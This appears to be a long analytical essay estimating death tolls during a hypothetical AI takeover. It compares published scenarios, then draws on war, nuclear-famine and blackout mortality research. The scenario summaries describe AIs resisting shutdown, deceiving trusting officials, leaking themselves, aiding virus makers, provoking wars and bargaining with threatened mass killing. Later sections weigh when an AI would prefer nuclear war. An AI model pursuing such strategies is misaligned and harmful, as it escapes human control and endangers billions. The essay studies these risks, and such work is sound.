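*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, says that an AI would not have to go through the epidemic phase and that the book deliberately uses an especially slow scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The plot might then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9, skipping the chapter in which the disease spreads. The page describes this jump as entirely plausible but says it would have seemed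 less so to readers. In the faster version, perhaps nobody would die before the AI's victory and everybody would die after it. The book and its website therefore allow for a struggle that kills 830 million people or more and for one that kills nobody.

Critch and Tsimerman describe humans using disease in a similar way. Robotics companies and governments are fighting in several countries, and one company secretly prepares a lethal disease along with a vaccine for its own staff. After a government attacks another company, it releases the disease in desperation, hoping to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most of humanity dies within months. People command the machines, so this is not an AI takeover, but the company behaves much like the struggling AI in the model above.

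### Turning people against each other

In the taxonomy's scenario about AIs that intend to kill, humans do much of the early killing. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into giving it the code of a more capable system. It asks that system to take over the internet, and the two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent but less than half of humanity accept them as a government. These people then fight a world war against everyone who rejects AI rule. Critch and Tsimerman write that "a large portion of humanity" dies in battle before the AIs' supporters win.

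The scenario gives no death toll for the war. It later refers to "the few surviving humans", which suggests that most people died, though the phrase might only mean that few remained compared with the past. The ambiguity matters because 20% of humanity is about 1.7 billion people and 80% is about 6.6 billion. These deaths are collateral, because the war is fought over who will rule. The survivors live pleasantly under AI control until the AIs have built an economy that can run without humans. The AIs then begin to harvest living things, including people, for materials and fuel.

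The war in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario happens because the AIs reveal themselves while most of humanity can still oppose them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 avoids this by working through officials who trust it. Critch and Tsimerman's AIs might need to defeat their opponents after the announcement, but the announcement itself might be unnecessary.

Neither ending of *AI 2027* contains much of a fight. Humans do not resist in one, and in the "slowdown" ending Agent-4 does not resist when humans decide to shut it down, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, comes closest to examining the struggle itself. It explores what might happen if Agent-4 refused to be shut down and OpenBrain had stronger competitors.

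In this version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, Deep-2. It later publishes itself online so that any government with enough computing power can run it. More than a dozen countries do so, and many of them put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Agent-4 also helps a few terrorist groups start making dangerous viruses. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other.

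Iranian drones then strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot provoke a large enough war, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to humans. Elara-3 keeps control of Earth and gets a quarter of the rest of the universe for the United States and its allies, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 take the other three-quarters.

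These terms are generous to AIs that expected to lose. In Goldstein's bargaining model, a side with a 90% chance of winning would accept a quarter of what is at stake only if war would destroy more than about 72% of it. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts them because it wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and, like the humans it represents, prefers a small share to the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 thus gain from being able to kill huge numbers of people without having to do it. An AI in their position would have a reason to make the threatened death toll as high as possible, which would also mean more deaths if the talks failed.

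The scenario counts only four deaths, all hospital patients killed months earlier when another company's AI removed a safety check from medication software. The drone strikes might have killed more people, but the scenario gives no figure. There is no takeover under the definition used here, since the AIs get their share through a deal that they keep. But the author writes in a note that the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case the AIs would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. The author found it hard to say which outcome was more likely and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo also commented that the scenario might have ended in a third world war.

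### The scenarios compared

The table separately lists deaths before and after the AI secures its position, because a single total for each scenario would mix deaths in the struggle with deaths from later expansion.

| Scenario and phase | Main cause of death | Number killed | Before or after the AI is secure | Did the AI need the killing to win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Engineered disease, then drones | Almost everyone | After | No |
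| Yudkowsky and Soares, epidemic | Engineered disease | 10% in six months, then an unstated number | Before | It helped, but a faster AI could have won without it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, ending | Deliberate killing or the effects of industry | Everyone left | After | No |
| Critch and Tsimerman, war over AI rule | War between humans | "A large portion of humanity" | Before | Probably, once the AIs had revealed themselves |
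| Critch and Tsimerman, ending | Harvesting of living things for materials and fuel | Everyone left | After | No |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 scenario | Faulty hospital software; limited military strikes | Four counted | The AIs never take over | They prepared for mass killing but made a deal |

In all three scenarios that end in extinction, the AI kills the remaining humans after its victory is secure. Those endings depend on what the AI wants to do with the planet, and they are little help in estimating how many people would die in the struggle. Deaths before victory range from almost none to perhaps most of humanity.

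The AI's position explains much of this difference. Agent-5 has no need for violence because powerful people keep giving it more authority. Sable faces rivals it cannot reach, and Critch and Tsimerman's AIs face billions of opponents. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has an even clearer example of AIs strong enough to overthrow a government without anyone dying. Around 2030, superintelligent AIs in the United States and China organise a drone-assisted coup against the Chinese government. The AIs had planned the coup for years, and the government's own AI systems sabotaged its attempts to suppress earlier protests.

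The AI's need for human workers also delays the killing. Consensus-1 acts only after robots have filled large parts of the world with factories, and Critch and Tsimerman's AIs wait until their economy can run without people. Sable acts earlier but tries to preserve the infrastructure it depends on. The dates in these scenarios therefore depend on how soon AI could manage without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI is close to being able to sustain itself without humans, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never be able to. If AI always needs humans, it would have a lasting reason not to kill everyone.

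### What a scenario can show

Writing a detailed scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, or expose steps that do not work. The 2026 scenario first had an ending without a joint successor AI, and then one in which that AI enforced a treaty serving many nations, but both ran into problems. A scenario can also reveal which assumptions matter. AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video, and its published notes describe several changes that make Sable more like present AI systems. The plot still worked, which suggests that it does not depend on major breakthroughs in how AI is designed.

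But a story's coherence is not evidence that it is likely. Suppose a story has 20 turning points, and each has a 90% chance of happening as written if the earlier ones did. The whole story then has only about a 12% chance of happening. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, and say that their story is not a prediction. They are confident only about the ending. They compare it to a game against a strong chess program, in which a human can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves.

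The chess comparison doesn't help estimate how many people would die in the struggle. Many paths could lead to the same defeat, but the number of collateral deaths depends on which path the AI takes. Someone could be certain that AI would eventually kill everyone, or expect most people to survive under AI rule, and still have no idea whether the struggle would kill a thousand people or a billion.

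The writers also chose their stories for reasons unrelated to how likely each death toll was. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, so all their scenarios end with almost everyone dead. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed their plot to make it more believable, which left time for the epidemic. The *AI 2027* team says it was not trying to reach any particular ending, but it compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. *AI 2040*, the next big scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommends how governments should act, so it adds no new forecast of the toll.

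The number of stories in which an AI kills before it wins would therefore reflect the writers' choices more than the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and estimating the toll of the struggle requires a further guess about how it would unfold. The scenarios are vaguest about war. Critch and Tsimerman put no number on the "large portion" who die in battle and mention no deaths from hunger or disease, while the 2026 scenario covers its world war only in a note.

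## How many could die if the takeover became a war?

Nobody has fought a war against an AI, so estimates of the death toll have to draw on ordinary wars and models of nuclear war. How well those figures apply depends on who is fighting. People might fight an AI, they might fight each other over whether an AI should rule, or AIs might fight each other with people caught in between.

### Who would be fighting

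In a war between humans and an AI, the AI's strongholds would be data centres, power stations and factories, many of them in or near cities. A power station that runs a data centre often runs the local water pumps too, so bombing it would cut power to both. The AI would have reason to attack the ports, refineries and bridges that supply human armies. If it fought with drones, it would lose no soldiers, so only the human side would feel the grief and exhaustion that push governments towards peace.

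In the war over AI rule that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, people do most of the killing. This kind of war would most resemble past ones, with civilians dying from causes such as bombing, blockade and massacre. Supporters and opponents of the AI might live in the same street, as enemies have in many civil wars, so neither side could retreat behind a border. The AI's help could shorten the war if it made one side much stronger, but could just as easily prolong it if both sides had capable AIs.

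If AIs fought each other, most of the human deaths would probably be indirect, because the two sides would take the fuel, land and electricity that people need. Armies have often starved civilians in a similar way, by taking their food. But those armies usually needed people to bring in the next harvest, while an AI with its own robots might not need human labor.

### Deaths in conventional wars

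The Second World War killed 2% to 3.5% of the people then alive over six years. The First World War killed around 1%. Some earlier conquests, such as those of the Mongols, may have killed a larger share, but the records are too poor to be sure. At the yearly rate of the Second World War, a two-year war today would kill about 55 to 97 million people.

Recent wars have been far smaller, and researchers have studied their indirect deaths more closely. *Global Burden of Armed Violence*, a report by the research group Small Arms Survey (2008), recorded at least 208,300 violent deaths in armed conflicts between 2004 and 2007, or about 52,000 a year. Wars also caused at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year, mostly from preventable illnesses. Across the studies the report reviewed, between three and 15 people died indirectly for each person who died violently.

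In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the worst cases, researchers estimated up to 400,000 excess deaths each year from 2002, many of them indirect results of the war. Researchers usually make such estimates by asking a sample of households who has died and when, and working out the excess deaths from the answers. They then subtract the violent deaths to get the indirect ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumed peacetime death rate. Suppose 1.3 million people die during a year of war in a country of 60 million. If 15 in every 1,000 people would have died that year anyway, 900,000 deaths were expected and the war caused 400,000 excess deaths. If the correct rate was 18 in every 1,000, 1.08 million deaths were expected and the excess is 220,000. A country that has been poor and unstable for decades seldom has records good enough to determine which rate is right.

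*How Death Outlives War*, from Brown University's Costs of War project, covers the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, including those in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. It estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths and a total of at least 4.5 to 4.7 million, though the precise figure is unknown. The Express Tribune reported that the project put direct deaths at 906,000 to 937,000. Four times that range is 3.62 to 3.75 million, which rounds to the published estimate of indirect deaths. That estimate therefore seems to assume an average of four indirect deaths for every direct one, so we should not treat it as separate evidence that the ratio is correct.

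The ratio varies for several reasons. Small Arms Survey mentions the length and intensity of the war, people's access to basic care, and how well humanitarian relief works. Conditions before the war also matter, because measles kills many more children where few are vaccinated. The ratio also depends on when researchers stop counting. Costs of War points out that indirect deaths continue to rise long after the bombing, so a study that ends with the ceasefire will find a lower ratio than one that runs for another ten years. A very violent war can also have a low ratio because it has so many direct deaths to divide by.

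### From direct deaths to a total

Suppose a war over AI rule kills 20 million people by violence. If there are three indirect deaths for each direct one, another 60 million people die, for a total of 80 million, or about 1% of humanity. With a ratio of four, the total is 100 million, and with a ratio of 15, it is 320 million, or nearly 4% of humanity.

The ratio might be high in a war over a takeover. The people of Congo and Yemen received food and medicine from countries at peace, but a global war might leave no such countries. An AI or its enemies might also deliberately cut off electricity and fuel, which would kill people even without a war. But many of the people in such a war would start out healthier and better vaccinated than the populations in these studies. The war might also end within weeks, and engineers could then repair the damage if the winner allowed it.

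The ratio fits a war between human camps best, and it could be badly wrong for a war between AIs. If two AIs killed only 100,000 people by violence but took the fuel that a billion people needed to grow and move their food, multiplying by 15 would give 1.5 million indirect deaths, a small fraction of the actual number. A better estimate would start from how much food, fuel and power was left.

### Nuclear war and famine

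Even at the highest ratio, a conventional war would have to cause about 52 million violent deaths to kill a tenth of humanity. A nuclear war might kill as many people with fewer violent deaths, by causing famine. Burning cities would produce soot, and intense fires could lift it into the stratosphere, above the weather. Rain can't wash it out there, so it could block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Scientists measure the soot in teragrams, each a million tonnes.

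The review *Extinction of the human species* cites the best-known estimate of deaths from famine after a nuclear war. Xia and colleagues concluded in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia.

The researchers combined three computer models. A climate model calculated the cooling, darkness and lost rainfall that six different amounts of soot would cause. A crop model used these results to predict harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a third model predicted the fish catch. The researchers then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war. They assumed that people had eaten all stored food in the first year, that international food trade had stopped, and that half of the grain normally fed to livestock went to people.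 They also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive, and that everyone else would get nothing and starve.

| Soot (teragrams) | Weapons and explosive power of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of the 6.7 billion people in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
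| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war in which bombs hit the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries. In that war, the air over farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and crop production falls by about 90% within three to four years. Most of the people who starve live far from any explosion. For each person the bombs kill, nine to 18 go without food.

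These numbers depend as much on what people do as on the weather. Even in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, a halt to food trade would have left about 350 million people, or 5% of the world, without enough domestic food. That is more than the 255 million in the top row, where people eat some of the animals' grain. So in the smallest war, the halt to trade causes more of the hunger than the loss of sunlight does. With 47 teragrams of soot, 2.5 billion people in the model go without food, but there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops normally used as feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

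Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, studied how much such measures could help after 150 teragrams of soot. They considered rationing, saving food for the coldest years, and quickly expanding production of foods that depend less on the climate, such as cold-tolerant crops. They found that adaptation and trade could greatly reduce the famine. But trade might be hard to maintain. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that the food trade withstands small disruptions well but is vulnerable to large ones.

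All this would be particularly hard during a takeover, because governments would have to ration grain and keep ships moving while an AI might still be attacking their ports and payment systems. The 2022 model also omits some losses that any nuclear war would bring, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. But it overstates the need for food by counting people killed by the bombs among those who must be fed.

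Some other effects would hardly change the total. For example, soot and damage to the ozone layer would alter the amount of ultraviolet light reaching the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that in the 150-teragram war, this would change the number of skin-cancer deaths over a century by about 17,000. Allowing for famine reduces that figure to about 1,100, because so few people would live long enough to get the disease.

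### The dispute over soot

Critics of the famine estimates mostly dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups that reached opposite conclusions about such a war. The groups use different soot inputs in their climate models and disagree about what kind of fire a nuclear explosion would cause in a crowded city.

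Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They studied the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, not far below the 5 teragrams in earlier work, but the vast majority stayed low enough for rain and snow to remove it much sooner than if it had risen higher. No simulation produced a nuclear winter. When the team placed 5 teragrams high in the atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies, so the two groups disagree much more about the fires than about how soot affects the climate.

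Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the effect on climate depended on how much fuel burned. When they simulated 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and had no effect on the average global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier simulations. A famine might still peak in the second year, but survivors would face fewer bad harvests.

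Evidence from forest fires has not settled whether significant cooling is likely. Xia's team took confidence from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, whose smoke absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose high into the stratosphere. But the Los Alamos team cites large forest fires to support its view that significant cooling is highly unlikely. Forests burn differently from cities, and modern cities contain different materials from the wooden ones that burned in the 1940s.

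The researchers are also split by employer. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their scientists' judgment. Many of the university scientists also have a political aim, because they believe their results weaken the case for striking first. The Livermore study's results partly match what each side expected, so the study is hard to dismiss as partisan.

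The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence for the US Congress without choosing a side. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosion to the famine and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

The National Academies also judged that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Their example of a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the deadliest row of the table. But the judgment that countries would hold weapons back reflects how armies plan to use them. An AI that controlled the launch systems and wanted to kill as many people as possible might ignore those plans and aim every warhead at the cities with the most material to burn.

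Both laboratory studies simulated only 100 small weapons, which leaves more room for doubt about the larger wars. Even if no soot reached the stratosphere, the largest war would kill 360 million people directly. That is over 5% of the population in the model, a larger share than the Second World War killed. Applying the lowest ratio of indirect to direct deaths from recent wars would add more than a billion deaths. About two-thirds of the people in the seven target countries would then have died, so the ratio may not hold on this scale. Such a war still seems likely to kill several hundred million people, whoever is right about the soot.

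### Why survivors are little reassurance

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Vermeer also summarised the findings in Scientific American. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to hit every place where people live or to irradiate all the farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

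We can learn very little from this finding about how many people would die. The team chose not to study anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A war that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave 8.3 million people, far more than a few thousand. The deadliest war in the table leaves well over a billion people with food, so it is consistent with RAND's conclusion.

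Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world could kill the survivors over any length of time. That may be true, but most of those deaths would come after the struggle.

RAND's conclusion also applies to today's arsenals. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that countries had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and could now afford many more. The commenter put the full cost of an intercontinental missile and its warhead at $50 million to $100 million. At the higher price, one year of American military spending, then about $700 billion, would buy 7,000. If AI-run factories made weapons much cheaper during an arms race, a later war could begin with far larger arsenals.

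### Would an AI want a nuclear war?

A nuclear war would damage much of what an AI needs. Explosions would destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories, and kill the engineers who know how to run them. A weapon that explodes high above the ground also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage power grids and electronics across a region. This might make nuclear weapons attractive to humans fighting an AI. Soot would also harm an AI that relied on solar power, because the largest war in the 2022 model cuts sunlight over farmland by up to about three-quarters.

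Ross says some scientists use the term "self-assured destruction" for a nuclear attack that ruins the attacker's own harvests, even if nobody fires back. Until robots can do all its work, an AI would also depend on people who need food. A famine that killed most of the world's electricians and miners might therefore defeat an AI even if its computers survived the bombs.

Goldstein's bargaining model helps show when an AI might fight anyway. Suppose a quiet takeover has a 50% chance of success and would destroy 5% of what the AI hopes to win. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. If a nuclear war would raise the AI's chance of victory to 70% but destroy 40% of what it hopes to win, the expected value is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so the AI prefers the quiet takeover.

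However, a very patient AI that mainly wants resources beyond Earth could see ruined factories as a delay of a few decades and value the war at nearly 0.7. If it could not rebuild, for example because its last chips would fail before it could make new ones, winning would be worth almost nothing.

An AI close to defeat might have less to lose from a war. If engineers were about to delete every copy of it they could find, it might prefer a war that destroyed 90% of the world's computers to losing access to all of them. It could also gain from a nuclear war without launching any weapons itself, if the governments hunting it attacked each other.

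### A war that gets out of control

An AI could cause a nuclear war even if it didn't want one. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling the weapons. For example, a government that believed a rival could soon use AI to find all its hidden missiles and submarines would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons while it still could. In a takeover, a government might feel the same pressure if it thought it was about to lose control of its forces to an AI, or if it blamed a rival for an attack the AI had carried out.

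An AI might still start a conventional war, believing it could keep the war limited, and it might predict governments' behavior well enough to be right. But in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cannot provoke the large war they hope for. An AI could similarly fail to stop a war it did not want.

A small chance of escalation can add more expected deaths than the war the AI intended. Take the earlier example of a conventional war that kills 20 million people directly and 100 million in total. If it has a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear war like the one with 27 teragrams of soot, and everyone without food dies, that chance adds about 150 million expected deaths. If almost none of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the same chance adds only about 10 million, from the nuclear war's direct deaths. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere could therefore change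 the expected toll by more than the 100 million deaths from the conventional war.

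## How many would die if power, food and medical supply failed?

A takeover could leave a city without electricity even if nobody bombed it. An AI might shut down the grid to blind its opponents, a cyberattack might do more damage than the attacker intended, or power station workers might be too frightened to leave home. Water pumps, fuel stations and pharmacies all need electricity, so a long blackout causes shortages of water, medicine and food. Researchers have measured the deaths from blackouts that lasted between ten hours and several months. No industrial country has gone without power for a year, so estimates for that case rest on models and judgment.

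### From the first hours to the next harvest

People who use electrical medical equipment at home would be in danger first. A home ventilator stops when its battery runs out, often within hours. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of New York households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and nearly 17% do in some neighbourhoods. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a proposal for how governments could respond to an AI outside human control, warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That seems far too high, because even if the 7.6% rate held worldwide, fewer than 200 million households would include a user, and not all of this equipment keeps people alive.

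Other people die in accidents in the first hours. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* describes carbon monoxide as a major hazard after widespread outages, because people run generators and cooking equipment indoors. Candles start fires, and cars collide at junctions where the traffic lights have failed. Lifts stop in tall buildings, and *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that during the city's 2003 blackout, buildings of more than six floors also lost the pumps that supply drinking water.

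Over the next few days, the number of deaths depends mostly on the weather. A healthy adult can get through a mild spring night without heating, but an 85-year-old in an unheated flat may not survive freezing weather. Water treatment works and sewage pumps run on generators until the fuel runs out. People can live only a few days without water, so they then drink from rivers and ponds that may contain untreated sewage.

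Dialysis patients usually need treatment three times a week, and a clinic needs electricity and a lot of clean water to provide it. Many patients would die within a week or two if every clinic closed. Insulin keeps for about a month without a refrigerator, so people with type 1 diabetes might live until their own supply and the local pharmacy's ran out.

In a power failure, shops run short of food well before the country does, because supermarkets rely on frequent deliveries and lorries cannot refuel at stations whose pumps have no power. Grain may still fill silos hundreds of kilometres away. If the power stays off for months, those stocks shrink too, and survival comes to depend on what farmers can grow without electricity.

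### What short blackouts have done

The blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003 cut power to all of New York City, home to about eight million people. Anderson and Bell (2012) used death records from 1987 to 2005, adjusted for the season, the weather and long-term trends, and found about 90 excess deaths. Deaths from accidents rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. Most of the extra deaths were from disease, because far more people die of disease than of accidents on an ordinary day.

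The Texas freeze of February 2021 was much worse. More than two-thirds of Texans lost power, for an average of 42 hours, while temperatures fell far below freezing. Svitek (2022) reported a final official toll of 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia. The state counted a death only if an official had linked it to the storm. The toll therefore included car crashes on icy roads, which a working grid would not have prevented, but left out many victims whose death certificates mentioned only heart disease.

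BuzzFeed News (2021) instead used weekly death records to estimate 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a plausible range of 426 to 978. One of the dead was Julius Gonzales, an 80-year-old who drove to his dialysis clinic, found it closed for lack of power, and died at home the next morning. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease as the cause. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who studies excess mortality, later estimated 814 excess deaths, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Neighbouring states that had the same storm but kept their power had no such rise in deaths, which suggests that most of these people would have survived the cold if their heating had worked.

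On 28 April 2025, in mild weather, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity for around ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used a model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. They estimated about 167 excess deaths in Spain over the first three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and more than half were among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear rise in Portugal. An earlier Spanish study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths, but its range included zero.

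Over the whole week, the evidence for excess deaths in Spain disappeared. Konstantinoudis and Riou think the blackout may have hastened the deaths of some very frail people by a few days. Adding four fairly normal days also made a small effect harder to detect. Either way, a ten-hour blackout in spring seems to have killed very few people who would otherwise have lived much longer.

Mortality after a power outage depends heavily on local conditions. After Hurricane Irma in Florida, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found roughly 25% higher mortality within seven days in nursing homes that lost power. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found only a small increase in homes that lost power or water during the Texas freeze. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage in the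 Tokyo area had little effect on mortality.

### Five months in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left large parts of the island without power for months. The official death toll remained 64 until the following year. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* explains that this toll included only people whose death records named the hurricane as a cause. Most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster, and some feared legal liability if they blamed the storm.

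The government then commissioned George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which compared all registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number predicted from trends since 2010. It adjusted for the roughly 8% of the population who had left, since a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. The study estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted the figure. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, notes that the method does not depend on the certified cause of death.

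Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), a separate team, could not get recent death records from the government, so they surveyed 3,299 households door to door for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The range is wide because the survey found only 38 deaths after the hurricane among 9,522 people. At the 2016 death rate, 23 or 24 of those people would have died anyway. That leaves 14 or 15 excess deaths in the sample, each representing more than 300 on the island. Three more or three fewer deaths in the sample would have changed the estimate by nearly 1,000.

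But the survey also undercounted deaths, because nobody was left to answer the door when a person who lived alone had died. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740. The university's figure still falls well within the survey's range, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The university's study, which is based on all registered deaths, is much more precise. A later review, cited in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, concluded that between 3,000 and 3,500 people may have died.

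The power failure did not cause all of these deaths, since the storm also destroyed homes and roads. In the survey, families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or prevented medical care. In 14.4% of households someone could not get medicines, and 9.5% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. The average household went 84 days without power and 68 days without water between the storm and the end of December.

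The table compares the four blackouts. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume the outages affected 45 million people in Spain, 8 million in New York, 20 million in Texas and 3.3 million in Puerto Rico.

| Blackout | Typical time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people affected | Deaths per million for each day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 167 | 4 | 9 |
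| New York, 2003 | 1 to 2 days | 90 | 11 | 6 to 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 42 hours | 702 | 35 | 20 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–2018 | at least 84 days | 2,975 | 900 | at most 11 |

The daily rates are fairly close, considering how much the events differed. Texas stands out because of the cold. Puerto Rico went without power at least 48 times as long as Texas, but its daily rate was lower. One reason is that planes and ships kept bringing food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, where the grid was working. People could also leave, and those who needed dialysis or oxygen had the strongest reason to.

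### Farming without electricity

If the failure were worldwide, no unaffected region would be left to send help. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how such a failure would affect harvests. Most of the team belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. The paper lists four possible causes of a global grid failure: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stay at home.

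They looked at maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They used maps of farmland from around 2010 to fit a statistical model of how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they changed the inputs to match a world without industry and calculated the new yields.

In the model, farmers still have tractor fuel in the first year, because above-ground stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in diesel and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. But irrigation that depends on powered pumps stops, and only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide is left. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticide, so they plough with cattle and use only cattle manure as fertiliser.

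| Crop or region | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| Africa | about 26% | about 26% |

Soybean yields hold up well at first because soybeans take nitrogen from the air, but they fall when the machinery stops. African farmers lose least because many of them already use few industrial inputs. Some areas of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their crop production.

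The true losses would probably be larger, partly because Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seeds. Many farmers in rich countries buy new seed from large companies each year, and most maize grows from hybrid seed that specialists have to produce. Modern cattle are also not bred for ploughing. The study allows one animal for every five hectares, so a 500-hectare farm that now runs on a few tractors would need 100 trained oxen. Earlier work, based on pre-industrial yields, had estimated a 60% fall.

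The model's deeper weakness is that it compares farms that use few inputs today with farms that use many. Farmers who have just lost electricity would lack the tools, seeds and experienced neighbours that farmers who have always worked by hand can rely on. The model also predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, an odd result that the researchers suspect comes from poorly matched data. The general pattern, in which the most industrial farms lose the most, is more reliable than any single percentage.

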